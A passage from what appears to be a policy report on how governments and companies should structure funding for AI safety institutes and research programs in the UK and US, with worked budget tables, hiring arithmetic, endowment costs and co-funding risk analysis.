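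| Total budget, £ million | 2027–28 | 2028–29 | 2029–30 | 2030–31, if the extra money ends | Largest yearly fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal amounts | 100 | 100 | 100 | 60 | 40% |
| Rising | 80 | 100 | 120 | 60 | 50% |
| Rise and taper | 90 | 120 | 90 | 60 | 33% |
| Early peak | 120 | 100 | 80 | 60 | 25% |

The rising path is the easiest for the institute to absorb but leaves the largest drop if the funding ends. It makes sense only if the next spending review treats the £120 million reached in 2029–30 as the institute's normal budget. If the extra money is temporary, the government should taper it and avoid using it for permanent posts. Ministers rarely have to say whether an increase is permanent when they announce a total, and after an incident they want to announce a large one.

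The choice between one-time and permanent money has also come up in the US defense budget. Senate appropriators moved nearly $69 billion that the administration had requested as one-time spending into the regular yearly budget, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate Bill Gives Space Force $54.8B, Below $59.1B Request* (2026). That makes the money easier to renew, though Congress must still approve it every year.

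A growth path set in a UK spending review lasts only as long as the government's priorities. DSIT calls its figures a guide and says it will move money away from programs that disappoint, and a new government can hold a new review. Germany's Pact survived partly because 17 governments had signed it, but no comparable agreement protects the AI Security Institute's budget.

### Up-front awards and a permanent core

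NSF already commits the full cost of its standard grants up front. This protects a project from later cuts by Congress but, as at NIH, not from cancellation, and NSF canceled more than a thousand grants in 2025. British departments usually pay grants as costs arise, and Treasury rules discourage paying before the money is needed. The rules do allow a department to move some money between years, and in 2025–26 DSIT moved £180 million set aside for EU programs into later years. This flexibility helps the department, but a grantee cannot rely on it.

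The Canadian government pays the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), a charity, to run part of the country's AI Safety Institute research program. If a government transferred a whole program's money to such a body at the start, a later minister would find it much harder to take back. But ministers and auditors would have less control over how the charity spent it.

The timing of awards matters as much as the accounting. Suppose that after an AI incident a government promises $300 million over five years, and that a research team costs $500,000 a year. The government can spend the money in two ways.

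- **One large call.** The agency chooses 120 five-year projects in the first year and pays them in yearly installments, which uses the whole $60 million a year.
- **A core and yearly calls.** A public institute gets $20 million a year for 40 permanent teams. Another $40 million a year pays for 40 new two-year projects, each funded in full at the start.

Both plans fund 600 team-years if nothing changes, although 40 of the second plan's team-years fall in the year after the program ends. Suppose a new government halves the budget at the start of year 4, keeping the institute's core and taking the whole cut from the calls.

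| Year | Budget | New projects, one large call | Teams at work, one large call | New projects, core and calls | Teams at work, core and calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $60 million | 120 | 120 | 40 | 80 |
| 2 | $60 million | 0 | 120 | 40 | 120 |
| 3 | $60 million | 0 | 120 | 40 | 120 |
| 4 | $30 million | 0 | 60 | 10 | 90 |
| 5 | $30 million | 0 | 60 | 10 | 60 |

The program ends up the same size under both plans. One large call leaves 60 teams without money mid-project, while a core with yearly calls lets every project finish and takes two years to shrink the program to 60 teams. If the government canceled everything at the start of year 4, all 120 teams would stop under the large call, but only the 40 teams at the institute would stop under the other plan.

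Yearly calls also let the agency change direction. Under a single large call, a researcher who finishes training in year 2 cannot apply for a grant until year 6, and an agency that learns something from an incident in year 3 cannot fund new work on it until then. Yearly calls start more slowly, with 80 teams at work in the first year instead of 120. A government that expects transformative AI within two or three years might accept the risk of a messy end to the program in return for 40 more teams immediately.

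The core of permanent staff should stay small. As the table shows, it is the only part of the second plan that a cancellation cuts off at once, and a large core also leaves less money for calls for proposals when the budget shrinks. But a core that is too small cannot judge proposals or test models. In July 2026, according to Transformer, the UK institute had almost six times the US center's money and more than three times its staff. OpenAI and Anthropic credited the UK institute, not the US center, with finding flaws in their newest models. The administration also let the US center publish little, so money explains at most part of the difference.

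### Hiring on government pay

Government offices are slow to turn new money into staff. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told Congress in July that the experts the center needs could easily earn more in the private sector, FedScoop reported. He wants to attract them for "tours of duty", meaning a few years in government before they return to industry or research.

Tours of duty would soften a hiring slump. Suppose a center of 40 people doubles in a year and then stops growing. If tours last two years, half the staff leave each year, so the center hires 60 people in the year of growth and 40 the next, a drop of a third. If only 5% leave each year, it hires 42 and then 4. High turnover keeps jobs open after growth stops, and few staff expect to stay.

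A center of 40 that loses half its staff each year has to recruit 20 people a year just to stay the same size, and half its staff are always new. Many of those leaving will join the companies whose models they tested, so the government needs a waiting period before they can work on matters they handled at the center. If the waiting period is too long, it will discourage people from joining the center.

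The center's budget is $10 million. If it jumped to $100 million in one year, most of the increase would probably go to contractors and computing power. Raising the budget in steps, to $20 million, $40 million, $70 million and then $100 million, would give the center time to hire. Congress could write these amounts into the bill that puts the center into law, but the bill already in the House sets a single yearly figure.

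### Handovers, endowments and overhead

A handover clause needs the next funder to be involved when it is written. In the UK, UK Research and Innovation (UKRI) can fill that role because it has set aside £1.6 billion for AI from 2026 to 2030 and is already a partner in the Alignment Project. If every first-round project needed its whole grant again in a single year, the £27 million total would be under 7% of UKRI's yearly AI funding. UKRI wants to support explainable AI and AI systems with people in the loop, among other areas, but these only partly overlap with safety research. Before the next round begins, the Alignment Project could ask UKRI to reserve a small share of its AI funding for the strongest projects.

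In the United States, the natural next funder is NSF, but its own budget is in dispute. A handover clause for a university safety center would therefore be more credible if the university made the commitment, as Swiss universities do when they create professorships. For a center with $2 million a year, the university might promise two permanent posts by year 3. Because this would commit the university to a young field, it would want to define the posts broadly enough that the holders can follow the field as it changes.

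An endowment would protect an institute from yearly budget decisions better than any other design, but it would be expensive. To pay the UK institute £60 million a year at a 4% payout, the government would need £1.5 billion, more than six times what it plans to spend on the institute in the four years to 2030. At the same payout, replacing the US center's current $10 million a year would take $250 million, or about 25 years of appropriations. If the UK government borrowed the £1.5 billion at 4.5%, it would pay £67.5 million a year in interest, slightly more than the institute would receive. It would be paying mainly to constrain later governments, and a later parliament could still take the money back. An endowment also cannot provide what an institute most needs from government, such as early access to unreleased models or classified information about threats.

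Overhead terms matter more for public calls than for philanthropic ones, because universities win more of the money. At UKRI's usual rate of 80% of full cost, a £450,000 grant would fund a project costing the university £562,500. A large university can cover the other £112,500, but a nonprofit with three funders and no tuition income may not be able to. A government that wants both to apply should pay nonprofits the full cost.

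### Sharing the bill with companies and donors

The Alignment Project has 16 funders, including three national safety institutes, two other British public funders and four companies (OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic), so one can leave without the program closing. OpenAI gave £5.6 million of the £27 million, about a fifth, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. If OpenAI left, the others would have to raise their contributions by 26% to replace its share, which would be difficult but possible.

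Joint funding makes a program more stable only if the funders would leave for separate reasons. Suppose five funders each supply a fifth of a program's budget and each has a 10% chance of leaving in a given year. If they decide independently, the chance of losing three or more in the same year is less than 1%. If a single event would cause all five to leave, that chance is 10%. The average loss is the same in both cases, but the program is far more likely to collapse in the second.

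The partners in AI safety research share some financial risks but not all. A fall in AI shares would hurt the companies and many of the donors at once. Government money follows a different pattern, as when the UK gave its AI safety institute more just after a run of incidents, while some companies were under pressure to slow down. An AI crash would still lower governments' tax receipts, and a government might lose interest if AI seemed to have stalled. But if a public funder supplies half of a joint program, the partners are much less likely to all leave at once.

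Money from companies raises another problem. The AI Security Institute accepts money for the Alignment Project from OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models it tests. Capacity's *OpenAI and Microsoft boost UK AI Alignment Project* (February 2026) raised the question of digital sovereignty, meaning a country's control over its own technology. The new AI Biosecurity Lab depends more heavily on companies, with £100 million from the government and up to £200 million offered by OpenAI and Anthropic in credits for using their models. The credits cannot pay salaries, they tie the lab's work to two suppliers, and they cost the companies less than their face value.

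Companies that support a testing body may simply want good tests. OpenAI also asked US policymakers to give the American center more money, the Associated Press reported, and techUK did the same for the British one. But a grantee who hopes for a second award has some reason to avoid embarrassing a funder, no matter who chose the projects. That risk is smaller if each company pays its whole pledge into a common fund at the start and has no vote on the grants. A company could still refuse to renew its support, but it could not punish a particular project.

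A fee would go further, because a company could not withdraw it. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice* (2026), a draft spending bill for 2027 that also covers NIST, would let the International Trade Administration keep and spend $12 million in fees. If Congress charged $2 million for each of ten models tested in a year and let the US center keep the money, the center's budget would triple to $30 million. Congress would have to make the tests compulsory by law, since a company could decline a voluntary test. Fee income would also fall whenever companies released fewer models, so Congress would have to keep funding the core budget.
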